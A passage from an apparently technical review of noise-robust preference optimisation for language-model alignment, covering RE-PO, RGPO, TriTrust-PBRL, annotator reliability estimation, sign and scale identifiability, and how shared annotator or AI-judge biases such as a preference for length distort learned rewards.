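For DPO, this gives back the Bradley–Terry probability exactly, but for the other losses it can change what the model learns. IPO penalises the squared distance between h, the DPO reward gap before multiplication by β, and a target of 1/(2β), which keeps the gap from growing without limit. Substituting this loss into the formula gives p = σ(2h/β), because the squared terms cancel. There is no longer a target, so for a fully trusted label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The robust version of IPO is therefore closer to DPO with a different scale, and some of its advantage over IPO may come from the new loss rather than from handling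 noise.

The formula also changes CPO, whose ordinary loss includes a term that raises the probability of the chosen response regardless of what happens to the rejected one. The formula makes that term part of the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the new objective can differ from the original for losses that are not likelihoods.

### One annotator in the main experiments

Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with each of the four losses, with and without RE-PO. The table shows win rates, adjusted for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the trained model's responses to 805 prompts with those of a reference model.

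| Loss | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, RE-PO | Llama-3-8B, ordinary | Llama-3-8B, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% |

RE-PO also raised every score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, by 0.5 to 5.4 points. A win rate near 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so some of the gains could be due to chance, but probably not all of them. Training took about 11% longer on average.

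The seven-point gain for DPO on Mistral depends on the settings. With other starting reliabilities or values of α, the length-adjusted win rate was between 30.1% and 33.4%, a gain of 1.6 to 4.9 points. Some of these settings did worse than ordinary DPO on the unadjusted win rate or on Arena-Hard. The researchers used the best settings from this comparison for their main results and ran both on the same benchmarks, so the seven-point gain is probably somewhat overstated.

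The datasets in these experiments do not record who labelled what, so the researchers treated every label as coming from one "virtual annotator" with one q. In the Llama-3 data, the labels came from a reward model, ArmoRM, rather than from people. With a single q, labels that the model gives the same probability always get the same confidence, whoever produced them. RE-PO then amounts to DPO with a noise-tolerant loss whose assumed error rate adjusts during training. The gains in the table come from that loss and, for IPO, perhaps also from the change of objective.

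The researchers justify the simplification by noting that a pool of annotators behaves like one annotator with their average reliability. This is correct for the flip model if annotators receive pairs at random. But the average doesn't show whose labels deserve more weight, and it is wrong for particular subjects if, say, novices label all the legal questions.

MultiPref, with 227 identified annotators, allows a better test. On this dataset, RE-PO raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 30.2% to 32.9% on Mistral and from 36.3% to 40.4% on Llama-3, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The gain on Llama-3 is about the same size as the gains with one virtual annotator. Ordinary DPO has neither a tolerant loss nor individual reliabilities, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with one q shared by all 227 annotators would separate them.

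The estimated reliabilities differed between annotators. Most were close to 1, but there was a tail of much lower values, which persisted when the researchers changed the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99. Higher starting values moved the main group closer to 1, so the estimates depended on the starting value as well as the data.

Some labels to which RE-PO assigns low confidence look clearly wrong. In one example from the Mistral data, the prompt required only a number classifying a text about a film. Both responses gave the right number and a short explanation, but the preferred one then made up and answered more problems, getting some wrong. RE-PO assigned this label a confidence of 0.037.

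### Estimating reliability before training

If several people have labelled each pair, a developer can estimate reliability from their agreement before training, without using the language model's predictions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, does this with a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

RGPO applies the Dawid–Skene method to three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or they are tied. EM estimates a three-by-three table for each annotator, giving the probability of each answer for each true preference. The annotator's reliability is the average of the three probabilities of answering correctly. The MultiPref average of 0.646 is well above the one third expected from guessing, but much lower than most of RE-PO's estimates for the same people. One reason is that RGPO, unlike RE-PO,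 assumes every pair has a single true answer, so it counts disagreement on close pairs as error.

EM also gives the most probable true answer for each pair. RGPO uses that answer as the training label and discards the pair if the answer is a tie. The remaining pairs get a weight based on how strongly reliable annotators agree. RGPO adds up the reliabilities of the annotators who chose A and of those who chose B, and converts the two sums into shares. It then calculates

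s = 1 − entropy of the shares, in bits

weight = ½[tanh(s) + 1]

and multiplies the pair's DPO loss by the weight. Agreement s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The weights vary much less, from 0.88 for a unanimous vote to 0.50 for an even split. If four equally reliable annotators divide three to one, s is 0.19 and the weight is 0.59, about two-thirds of the weight of a unanimous pair.

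RGPO uses ordinary loss weighting, with the limitations described earlier. In the Bradley–Terry model, a three-to-one split implies a moderate reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1. RGPO instead trains only on the majority answer, so its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the lower weight only makes the gradient smaller.

The researchers tested RGPO with DPO, SimPO and IPO on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. RGPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate in all 12 comparisons, by 0.06 to 11.7 points, and the Arena-Hard score in ten. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% and the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 46.6%.

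Only the MultiPref results involve identified annotators. HelpSteer2 does not say who gave each judgment, so the researchers treated each of the six positions in its records as an annotator. They found consistent differences between the positions, but these may reflect how the dataset orders its judgments. The largest gain came from training Llama-3 with SimPO on HelpSteer2. Ordinary SimPO had lowered the model's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%, and RGPO raised it only to 25.6%. This gain looks more like the result of repairing an unstable training run than of knowing which people to trust.

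For DPO on Llama-3 and MultiPref, the researchers removed parts of RGPO in turn:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| RGPO without reliability estimation | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain came from the new labels and discarded pairs. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under the ordinary vote, and so trained on 19% fewer pairs. This explains nearly all of the reported 19% reduction in training time. Part of the improvement in quality may therefore come from dropping contested pairs, which a developer could do by counting votes. The researchers tried removing judgments that annotators had marked as low-confidence, which raised the scores to 36.1% and 45.2%, but this removed only 4% of judgments. A fairer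 control would drop as many contested pairs as RGPO does without estimating anyone's reliability.

Weighting each pair by s itself, which gives evenly split pairs a weight of zero, produced an AlpacaEval 2 score of 35.5%, no better than ordinary DPO. Only milder weighting helped, which fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that low-confidence labels are still worth including.

### When the model judges its own labels

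RGPO's reliabilities depend on what other annotators chose, whereas RE-PO's depend on the model being trained. If that model has a bias, RE-PO will give less weight to the labels that could correct the bias.

Suppose most annotators prefer long answers, and the model has learned to give a long wrong answer an 80% chance of beating a short correct one. An expert with q = 0.9 always chooses the short correct answer. The expert's first labels get a confidence of 0.69. If the algorithm set the expert's reliability to 0.69, the next labels would get 0.36. If it then set the reliability to 0.36, it would treat the expert as usually wrong, and every vote for a short correct answer would push the model towards the long wrong one. With RE-PO's running average, the reliability estimate still falls, but more slowly.

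The expert's reliability settles at 0.60 instead of collapsing if half of their labels are on easier pairs, where the model gives the expert's choice a probability of 90%. But a vote for the short correct answer then pulls on the model with a strength of only 0.08, compared with 0.80 in ordinary DPO. The expert also loses influence on every other subject, because RE-PO gives each person a single reliability.

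More training data of the same kind won't remove the uncertainty about whether an individual label has been flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that when flipped and faithful labels are equally common, any test based on one label has an error rate of at least 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), even if the true reward gap Δ is known. That is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. The best possible test checks whether the label contradicts the sign of the gap. When the gap comes from a model, the evidence against a label is therefore that it disagrees with the model's prediction, which may be wrong.

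Discounting labels can also make the model's scores more extreme. As contradictory labels lose weight, the next fit produces larger score gaps between responses, which makes the remaining contradictory labels look less plausible. Luo and colleagues note that a fixed threshold for suspicious labels will then flag a growing share of the data, so they divide each gap by a measure of the gaps' typical spread before judging any label. This controls the size of the gaps but not their sign, so a model that prefers long wrong answers will still score them above the correct ones.

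*PLC-DPO* (2026), which also corrects labels using the model's own reward gaps, includes tests for this kind of self-confirmation. The researchers reversed 20% of the labels and recorded the flip probability the method assigned to each pair. It averaged 0.473 on reversed labels and 0.197 on the rest. A randomly chosen reversed label scored higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one 73% of the time. Unaltered labels still received about 62% of the total flip probability because they were four times as common, although some of them may already have been wrong.

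On 8,000 other pairs, the method's flip probabilities also predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the label, so they did not just reflect one training run. Only 1.9% of the correction happened in the first fifth of training, so the model had learned something from the uncorrected labels before most of the correction took place. These results are good evidence that the method can find random reversals. They are weaker evidence about biases that most annotators share, because the model learns those biases from the same early labels, and an independent reward model may share them.

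### The calibration condition

*RE-PO* includes a theorem that its reliability estimates converge to the true values. The proof has two steps. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the average confidence in an annotator's labels at the true q equals q, so the update leaves it unchanged. The likelihood of the labels also has only one peak as q varies, provided that the model's probabilities are not all one half. Repeated updates therefore approach the true q from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. (At exactly 1, every label has a confidence of 1 and the estimate never moves.)

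The theorem assumes unlimited data, full updates instead of small batches, and a "perfectly calibrated" model. Calibration usually means that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. The theorem's condition is much stronger, because it requires the model to give the correct preference probability for each pair, before any annotator error. Those probabilities are what the developer was trying to learn. The theorem therefore shows that RE-PO can estimate annotators' reliability when the model is already correct, but it does not show that the model and the reliabilities will converge to the correct values when they are learned together.

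Suppose the better response in every pair has a true preference probability of 80%, and an annotator reports faithfully 80% of the time. The annotator then picks the better response on 68% of pairs. Without a perfect key, the reliability that RE-PO infers for this annotator depends on the probability the model gives the better response.

| Model's probability for the better response | Inferred reliability |
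|---|---|
| 95% | 0.70 |
| 80% (correct) | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.95 |
| 68% | 1.00 |

An overconfident model underestimates annotators' reliability, and an underconfident one overestimates it. If the error affects everyone's pairs equally, the annotators' ranking stays the same, so the estimates can still show who is more reliable. But a length bias affects annotators unequally, because it lowers the estimates for those who don't share it.

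DPO may make the condition harder to meet. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that DPO training worsened the calibration of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, while training on example answers produced well-calibrated confidence. But the study measured confidence in answers to questions, which may not behave like the preference probabilities in RE-PO.

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a 0.5-billion-parameter model by reversing known shares of the labels in UltraFeedback. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, which the researchers calculated by treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. When they simulated two annotators and added noise to only one, the estimate for the other stayed stable. So RE-PO does not need perfect calibration to detect random reversals. But each simulated annotator labelled the whole dataset, so both labelled the same pairs, and far more of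 them than a real annotator would. The reversals also did not depend on the content of the responses, whereas errors caused by a shared preference for longer responses would.

Checking the model's predictions against new labels from the same annotators would not show whether the model meets the theorem's condition. In the table's last row, the model predicts that the annotator will choose the better response 68% of the time, which matches the annotator's actual rate exactly. The model would therefore pass the check, even though its rewards reflect the annotator's errors and RE-PO estimates the annotator's error rate as zero.

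## When reliability and reward can be told apart

RE-PO's theorem assumes a correct reward model and covers only the estimation of annotator reliability. If a developer learns rewards and reliabilities from the same labels, several combinations of the two may fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. In the scale model, neither the rewards nor the reliabilities are identifiable from labels alone, and one of the ambiguities can lead a developer to train a language model to do the opposite of what people want.

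### Scale and sign

The scale model predicts choices from the product βΔ, so labels provide information only about that product. In the earlier example, the careful annotator chooses response A 73.1% of the time and the hurried one 56.2%. At least three explanations predict exactly these figures.

| Explanation | β, careful | β, hurried | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original values | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
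| Rewards doubled, reliabilities halved | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Signs reversed | −1 | −0.25 | −1 |

The second explanation is harmless because it ranks responses in the same order as the first and still makes the careful annotator four times as reliable as the hurried one. Retuning the drift penalty compensates for its larger reward gaps.

In the third explanation, the rewards rank every pair backwards and both annotators usually prefer the worse response. In the earlier recipe example, reversing the rewards would cut how often the trained model gives the better answer from 88% to 12%. Jin and colleagues noted early on that multiplying all the scores or all the reliabilities by a negative number reverses the ranking, and that the loss stays the same if both change sign.

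The flip model has the same sign problem, because replacing q with 1 − q and Δ with −Δ leaves its formula unchanged. It has no exact scale problem, because an annotator's accuracy on very easy pairs reveals q. In the scale model, any nonzero β fits a single annotator's labels equally well if the rewards are rescaled to match.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the much more general result that observed behaviour cannot be split uniquely into what someone wants and how they pursue it, and that preferring simple explanations does not rule out badly wrong ones. They conclude that a learner needs some assumption about people that observation cannot supply. In the scale model, one such assumption is that most annotators prefer the better response.

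### What overlap between annotators settles

Hosseini and colleagues prove when scale and sign are the only things left undetermined. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a reward network and one signed reliability per annotator for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people compare recordings of an agent's behaviour. The theorem has two conditions:

- Chains of compared pairs connect all the items, so that it is possible to get from any item to any other.
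- Chains of shared pairs connect all the annotators whose reliability isn't zero. Two annotators are linked if both labelled the same pair and its two items differ in true reward.

If two solutions fit unlimited labels equally well, then one solution's rewards are the other's multiplied by a constant *c*, plus a constant *d*, and its reliabilities are the other's divided by *c*. The constant *c* can be negative, which is the sign problem again.

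The second condition matters because an annotator's labels determine only the product of β and the reward gaps. Suppose Ana, with β = 1, labels only recipes and Ben, with β = 0.25, labels only contracts. Ben's choices would fit equally well if Ben's β were 1 and the gaps between contracts were a quarter of their true size, or if Ben's β were −1 and those smaller gaps were reversed. If both label the same recipe pair, and Ana chooses the better answer 73.1% of the time and Ben 56.2%, the reward gap is the same for both, so Ben's β must be a quarter of Ana's. A pair of equally good recipes would not help, since both annotators would split evenly on it whatever their reliabilities.

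Annotators of language-model data don't compare answers to different prompts, so the first condition fails as stated. The proof still works within each prompt, where it determines the rewards up to a harmless additive constant. The second condition is harder to meet. Datasets such as MultiPref, where several people judge each pair, can meet it, but datasets with one label per pair cannot.

Real data is also limited. Ben would need to give about 250 labels on pairs like the shared one before a 95% confidence interval around 56.2% excluded 50%. With fewer labels, the data can't show whether Ben's β is positive or negative.

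A second theorem covers panels of AI judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use the scale model to rank language models, and assume that every judge may be asked about every pair of them. They require all reliabilities to be positive, on the grounds that AI judges rarely behave adversarially. The estimates then approach the scale model's true values as data accumulates, a stronger guarantee than BoRaEM's. In their simulations, the 95% confidence intervals of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained the true scores less often as data grew, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. They stress, however, that a judge's β measures how sharply the judge follows the ranking that the scale model has learned, and does not directly measure whether that ranking is correct.

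### Fixing the scale

The labels don't determine the scale, so developers choose one. BoRaEM fixes the typical size of the scores, Xu and colleagues set the geometric mean of the reliabilities to 1, and TriTrust-PBRL sets the largest absolute reliability to 1. These conventions differ in how a new annotator affects the scale. If two annotators have β values of 1 and 0.25, a gap of 1 between two responses' scores becomes 0.5 under the geometric mean convention. If an annotator who guesses almost at random (β = 0.001) joins them, the gap shrinks to about 0.06, even though the responses are the same. Under TriTrust-PBRL's convention the gap stays at 1, but it would change if the new annotator appeared more reliable than everyone else. Under either convention, a developer who changes the panel may need to retune the drift penalty.

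Information from outside the comparisons can replace the convention. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that predicts a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response. Multiplying both by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. To fix this, it proposes learning how often a response exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. The thresholds also determine the sign, because their order is known.

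### How a majority decides the sign

Setting the largest absolute reliability to 1 leaves two solutions, the correct reward and its negative. They fit the labels equally well, so which solution training reaches depends on where it starts.

TriTrust-PBRL starts every annotator at a reliability of 1 and sets the network's final layer to zero, so all reward gaps start at zero. The first update is therefore an ordinary Bradley–Terry step that counts every label equally. If a pair has a true gap of 1 and is labelled by three annotators with β = 1 and one with β = −1, the three each choose the better response about 73% of the time and the fourth about 27%. About 62% of the labels then favour the better response, and the learned gap turns positive. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, only about 38% favour it and the gap turns negative.

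After that, the reliabilities follow. The derivative of one label's loss with respect to β is

[σ(βΔ) − y]Δ

so an annotator who keeps choosing the response with the higher learned reward gains reliability, and one who keeps choosing the other loses it and may go below zero. Each change strengthens the ranking that caused it. The method finds the correct sign if reliable annotators win the first vote, which Hosseini and colleagues call the reliable-majority condition.

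The vote counts labels, and accurate annotators shift it more than weak ones, so it can favour the worse response even when most annotators are better than chance. Suppose three annotators are right 55% of the time, a fourth is right only 30% of the time, and all four label equally often. Only 48.75% of the labels then favour the better response, so training starts in the wrong direction. A few prolific workers, like the 20 or so who produced most of Anthropic's early data, could also determine the sign by themselves.

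In DPO, all reward gaps are zero when training begins. A separate reward model usually begins with a random output layer, but one line of code can set that layer to zero so that its reward gaps also start at zero.

### Simulated annotators

Hosseini and colleagues tested this with 500 simulated recordings whose true rewards they knew. Each of four simulated annotators labelled 256 pairs, and the learner used a reward function of the same form as the true one. A run counted as correct if the learned and true rewards correlated above 0.5. The table gives the share of correct runs out of 200.

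| Annotators | Zero start | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With the zero start, the majority won every time, whether or not it was right. With three reliable annotators and one reversed, the learned reliabilities averaged about 0.84 and −0.84 respectively.

A random starting direction should favour neither sign, yet the large random start did worse than chance when most annotators were reliable. The size of the first updates may explain this. TriTrust-PBRL stores each reliability as a raw value that starts at 0.01, and dividing by the largest value magnifies the first steps about a hundredfold. If the random reward gaps are large, a single step can push every annotator's reliability below zero, and the reward then starts fitting reversed labels.

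When the random starting gap was typically 0.5 or less, roughly what an ordinary network produces in this setting, at least 92% of runs with a reliable majority ended with the correct sign. At a typical gap of 1.4, the rate was between 13% and 35%.

The researchers then tried all 66 ways of dividing ten annotators into reliable, random and reversed. When reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, an average of about 99% of runs from the zero start found the correct sign, compared with 57% from the large random start. When the two groups were tied, the results were close to chance, and when reversed annotators outnumbered reliable ones, the learned reward usually had the wrong sign. The number of random annotators mattered little except near a tie, so reliable annotators need not be a majority of the whole group.

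The learned reliability was closer to zero when the adversary was less consistent. It was about zero when the fourth annotator answered backwards on a random half of the pairs and correctly on the rest, and slightly positive when they answered backwards on only a quarter. The model has one reliability parameter per annotator, so it can only describe the average of such behaviour.

### Robot control without shared pairs

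The same paper tests whether better reward learning leads to better behaviour. The researchers added TriTrust-PBRL to PEBBLE, an existing method that trains simulated robots from comparisons, and used four simulated annotators, three reliable and one reversed. In a task of sweeping an object into a hole, the robot trained with TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a system trained on the true reward. Ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached about half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate, though Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that it was not designed for annotators who reverse their choices. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative 570. The advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random, since random labels contain no information to recover.

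In a walking task with five annotators, a reversed annotator was often more useful than a random one. With two reliable and three random annotators, the robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random annotator with a reversed one raised the score to 533. This replacement helped in three of the four mixtures where the researchers could test it, but the difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each score is an average of only five runs.

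Another test on this task compared the scale and flip models on the same reward network, using two reliable annotators, two random and one reversed. The scale model reached about 950 and the flip model about 850. The two formulas make identical predictions for annotators with β of exactly 1, 0 or −1, which correspond to q of 1, one half and 0. The difference must therefore come from how the two models train, so it doesn't show that the scale model describes people better.

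In all these control tasks, each annotator labelled a separate set of pairs. This resembles real crowdsourcing but, as Hosseini and colleagues point out, breaks the theorem's second condition. The shared reward network connected the annotators instead.

When one reward network is trained on every annotator's labels, their reliability can sometimes be compared even if they judged different pairs. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and readability. If Ana's labels imply weights of 2 and 1, and Ben's labels on different pairs imply 0.5 and 0.25, then Ben's β is a quarter of Ana's, because the same two reward weights apply to everything they judge. But a large network can learn separate rules for recipes and contracts, and then Ana's recipe labels give no information about Ben's contract labels. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly note that an ordinary reward model's scores are comparable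 only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data.

### When three of five annotators share an error

A majority can also favour the wrong answer without anyone reversing their choices. Suppose five annotators label two kinds of pair in equal numbers. In the first kind, the answers are equally long and one is better, and all five annotators choose the better one 80% of the time. In the second, one answer is short and correct and the other is long and incorrect. Two annotators choose the correct answer 80% of the time, but the other three prefer long answers and choose the incorrect one 80% of the time.

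Overall, the two careful annotators are right on 80% of pairs and the other three on 50%. When the scale model fits rewards and reliabilities together, it estimates that the other three are more reliable than the careful two.

| Method | Lead of the better answer, equal length | Lead of the correct answer over the long one | β of the three | β of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting only the two | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 1 |
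| Pooling all labels | 1.39 | −0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Joint estimation | 1.39 | −1.39 | 1 | 0 |

Joint estimation measures each annotator against the ranking that best fits the labels, and three annotators with the same habit largely determine that ranking. The other two agree with it on pairs of equal length and contradict it on the rest, so they appear to be guessing. Pooling the labels gives the long incorrect answer a narrow lead, and estimating reliability makes that lead nearly six times as large.

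The damage depends on how often length and correctness conflict. If they conflict on one pair in five, the two careful annotators keep a reliability β of about 0.85, and the long answer leads by about 0.35. If they conflict on every pair, the careful annotators get a β of −1, and the model counts each of their votes for a correct answer as a vote for the long one.

The example violates conditional independence, the assumption that once the reward gap and each annotator's reliability are known, one annotator's choice gives no further information about another's. Here, if one of the three annotators picks the long answer against the evidence, the other two probably will as well. Dawid and Skene's method, Crowd-BT, BoRaEM and TriTrust-PBRL all rely on some version of this assumption.

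Shared errors are easiest to measure in AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The items had known answers, so the result may not apply exactly to preferences. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if a shared bias persists. When judges agree, its alternative method considers both the possibility that the label is right and the possibility that a bias produced the agreement. This method reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by 4.65% on average compared with tracking correctness and bias separately.

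Testing how well the model fits the labels will not reveal the problem either. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can perfectly represent a systematic preference, such as one for familiar formats. If every annotator adds the same bonus for length, it becomes part of each response's score.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a length term to the model and subtracting it afterwards fails to correct for length bias when every response has its own free score. Raising the scores of all long responses by 1 and lowering the length bonus by 1 changes no prediction. In tests on 48 sets of AI judgments, the comparisons contained no information about how to divide apparent quality between the response scores and the length bonus, and 26 times as many comparisons added none. The assumptions built into the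 fit determined the split. Where longer summaries really were better, subtracting the supposed length bias made the selection of good ones worse.

Choosing different pairs solves this problem. Xu and colleagues showed judges the same content in a short version and an elaborated one. Quality cancels in such a pair, so any preference directly measures how much the judge favours elaboration. The elaboration has to look substantial, because the judges penalised obvious padding. The effect was strong in several cheap models and close to zero in the most capable ones they tested.

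Developers can also make annotators' errors less dependent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) recommends hiding annotators' answers from one another. A shared chat room like the one Stiennon and colleagues used would make this harder. The paper also suggests grouping annotators whose errors are related and assuming independence only between groups, which requires at least three groups. In the example, treating the three annotators as one group would leave two independent annotators on the other side, but the developer would have to know which annotators belong together.

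A more elaborate model can estimate the groups from the data. *CARE* (2026) separates quality from hidden factors, such as length or style, that influence several AI judges at once, and its combined scores were more accurate than simple averages. In the example of the five annotators, two factors would explain everyone's choices perfectly, but we couldn't tell from the labels which factor was quality.

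### What a few check questions can settle

Choosing between a reward and its exact reverse takes little outside information. If the correctly signed reward would get 80% of check questions right, its reverse would get 20%. A majority of five questions then identifies the right sign 94% of the time, and a majority of nine 98%. This is why five check questions were enough to correct Crowd-BT when most of the simulated workers reversed their answers. A developer could also set the sign by requiring a positive reliability for one annotator whose work they have inspected.

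A simulation in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) suggests that the same idea works for AI judges with a shared bias. Even when all 20 judges leaned the opposite way from people, a small set of human labels (100 or 400) was enough to learn how the judges' scores related to human preferences, including the sign of the relationship.

The reward that the five annotators produced is right about pairs of equal length and wrong about the others, so reversing its sign would only exchange one error for the other. Check questions can expose the bias if they include short correct answers paired with long incorrect ones. On ten such questions, an annotator who likes long answers would get two right on average, and a careful one eight. The annotator who likes long answers would get five or more right in about 3% of tests. Ten questions with answers of equal length would show no difference, because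 all five annotators are equally good at those.

Once the bias is visible, the developer can give the two careful annotators more weight or let reliability depend on the kind of question. Giving the other three a negative β would be a mistake, because they are right about most pairs of equal length. Hosseini and colleagues add that reversing an annotator's labels makes sense only if all the annotators share a goal, because otherwise it could override a minority's legitimate values.

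A small set of trusted labels can provide a cautious test of whether to apply a correction. Xu, Zeng and colleagues applied their length correction only if the corrected model agreed with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected model did. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials, but only 34% of helpful ones passed with ten labels and 59% with forty.

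If the experts who wrote the answers to the check questions also prefer long answers, the three annotators who do will pass and the two careful ones will fail. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that a correction based on such a reference set will be wrong and that nothing will reveal the error. It proposes a way to measure how far the reference answers share the judges' errors. The method assumes that a single common factor causes the shared errors, but every real panel in the study failed the preliminary test of that assumption.

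## Errors that depend on the question or lean one way

Using a single reliability per annotator assumes that the annotator is equally accurate on every subject and that their mistakes favour neither response, which is true of few people. A cook judges recipes better than contracts, and an annotator who likes long answers tends to err towards the longer response. Letting reliability vary with the question can account for differences in expertise but not for a preference for length, because a bias can make most annotators choose the worse response, which random error alone is not expected to do.

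### When expertise varies by subject

Suppose Ana, a cook, has a reliability β of 1 on recipes and 0.25 on contracts, and labels nine recipe pairs for every contract pair. At a reward gap of 1, she picks the better answer 71.4% of the time overall, which corresponds to β = 0.92. Ben, a lawyer with β = 1, labels only contract pairs, the same number as Ana. If the developer uses 0.92 for Ana throughout, the fitted gap is 1.09 on recipes and 0.65 on contracts. Using a separate β for Ana in each subject recovers the true gap of 1 in both.

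*The Expertise Problem* stated this difficulty for RLHF in 2022 and tested it with four simulated teachers. Each teacher's β was 1 at the centre of a region of expertise and fell towards 0 away from it. The learner was PEBBLE, the robot-training method that TriTrust-PBRL extends. When a randomly chosen teacher answered each question, the robot scored 396 on balancing a pole and 259 on walking. When the teacher with the highest β for each question answered it, the scores were 756 and 890.

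Some comparisons fell between the regions, where every teacher had a low β. Choosing pairs of similar clips avoids many of these comparisons, and it raised the walking score to 950. On the pole task it lowered the score to 580, perhaps because similar clips provide little information about the reward. Each score is an average of five runs, and the pole scores varied widely between runs.

These gains came from choosing whom to ask, and the algorithm was given each teacher's true β. The paper acknowledges that β is unknown for real teachers. It suggests inferring expertise from how much a person's answers vary across similar questions, or training a network to predict expertise alongside the reward.

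The second suggestion makes the scale ambiguity worse, because the scale can then differ from subject to subject. Check questions on contracts, or one lawyer of known reliability, would fix the scale for contracts. A developer also has to keep the number of subjects small. MultiPref has about 184 labels per annotator, so ten subjects would leave about 18 for estimating each reliability.

### Why lowering reliability does not remove a bias

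Suppose the true reward rises by 2 for each unit of accuracy and does not depend on length. When two answers are equally long and one is a unit more accurate, annotators pick the more accurate one 88% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. When the more accurate answer is also one unit shorter, they pick it only 40% of the time.

Ordinary training fits both figures exactly. The first figure gives accuracy a weight of 2. The second figure requires a gap of log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, so the weight on length must be 2.4.

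A developer who distrusts the second kind of pair might give it β = 0.5. Fitting the model then requires 0.5 × gap = −0.4, so the gap becomes −0.8 and the weight on length rises to 2.8, whereas loss weighting would leave it at 2.4. The adjustment backfires because a positive β below 1 describes people who choose the better response less consistently but still more than half the time. If only 40% choose the accurate answer, the scale model therefore scores the other answer higher, and by a larger margin than it would with β = 1.

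Setting β = 0 removes these pairs from training. Accuracy keeps its weight of 2, but the remaining pairs contain no information about length, so the weight on length depends on the network's starting point and regularisation.

The developer could add pairs of equally accurate answers that differ by one unit of length. Annotators with the same taste for length as before would pick the longer answer 92% of the time. Experts without that taste would pick each answer half the time. The table shows the weight on length in each case, assuming equal numbers of labels for each kind of pair and β = 1 on all the other pairs.

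| β on pairs where length and accuracy conflict | No length-only pairs | Length-only pairs, same annotators | Length-only pairs, unbiased experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 | undetermined | 2.4 | 0 |

More labels from the same annotators only strengthen the evidence for the biased weights, and discarding the conflicting pairs no longer helps. The experts' labels reduce the weight on length, but with β = 1 the weight on accuracy also falls, to 0.9, because no two weights can fit all three kinds of pair. Lowering β on the conflicting pairs now helps because it gives the experts' labels more influence, but the model recovers the true weights only at β = 0.

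### Setting reliability after seeing the choice

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers β for some answers to a question and not for others. A language-model judge estimates D, the probability that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias such as the gambler's fallacy. The method then sets

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which it starts to distrust a label and k controls how sharply trust falls. An annotator who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps a high β, whereas lowering β for the whole question would also discount that person's answer.

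In the length example, suppose votes for the short, accurate answer get β = 1 and votes for the long one get β = 0.1. Training then scores the accurate answer 2.4 higher, even though 60% of annotators chose the long one. This is closer to letting the judge override the annotators. The method no longer models how people choose, because the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to more than 1.

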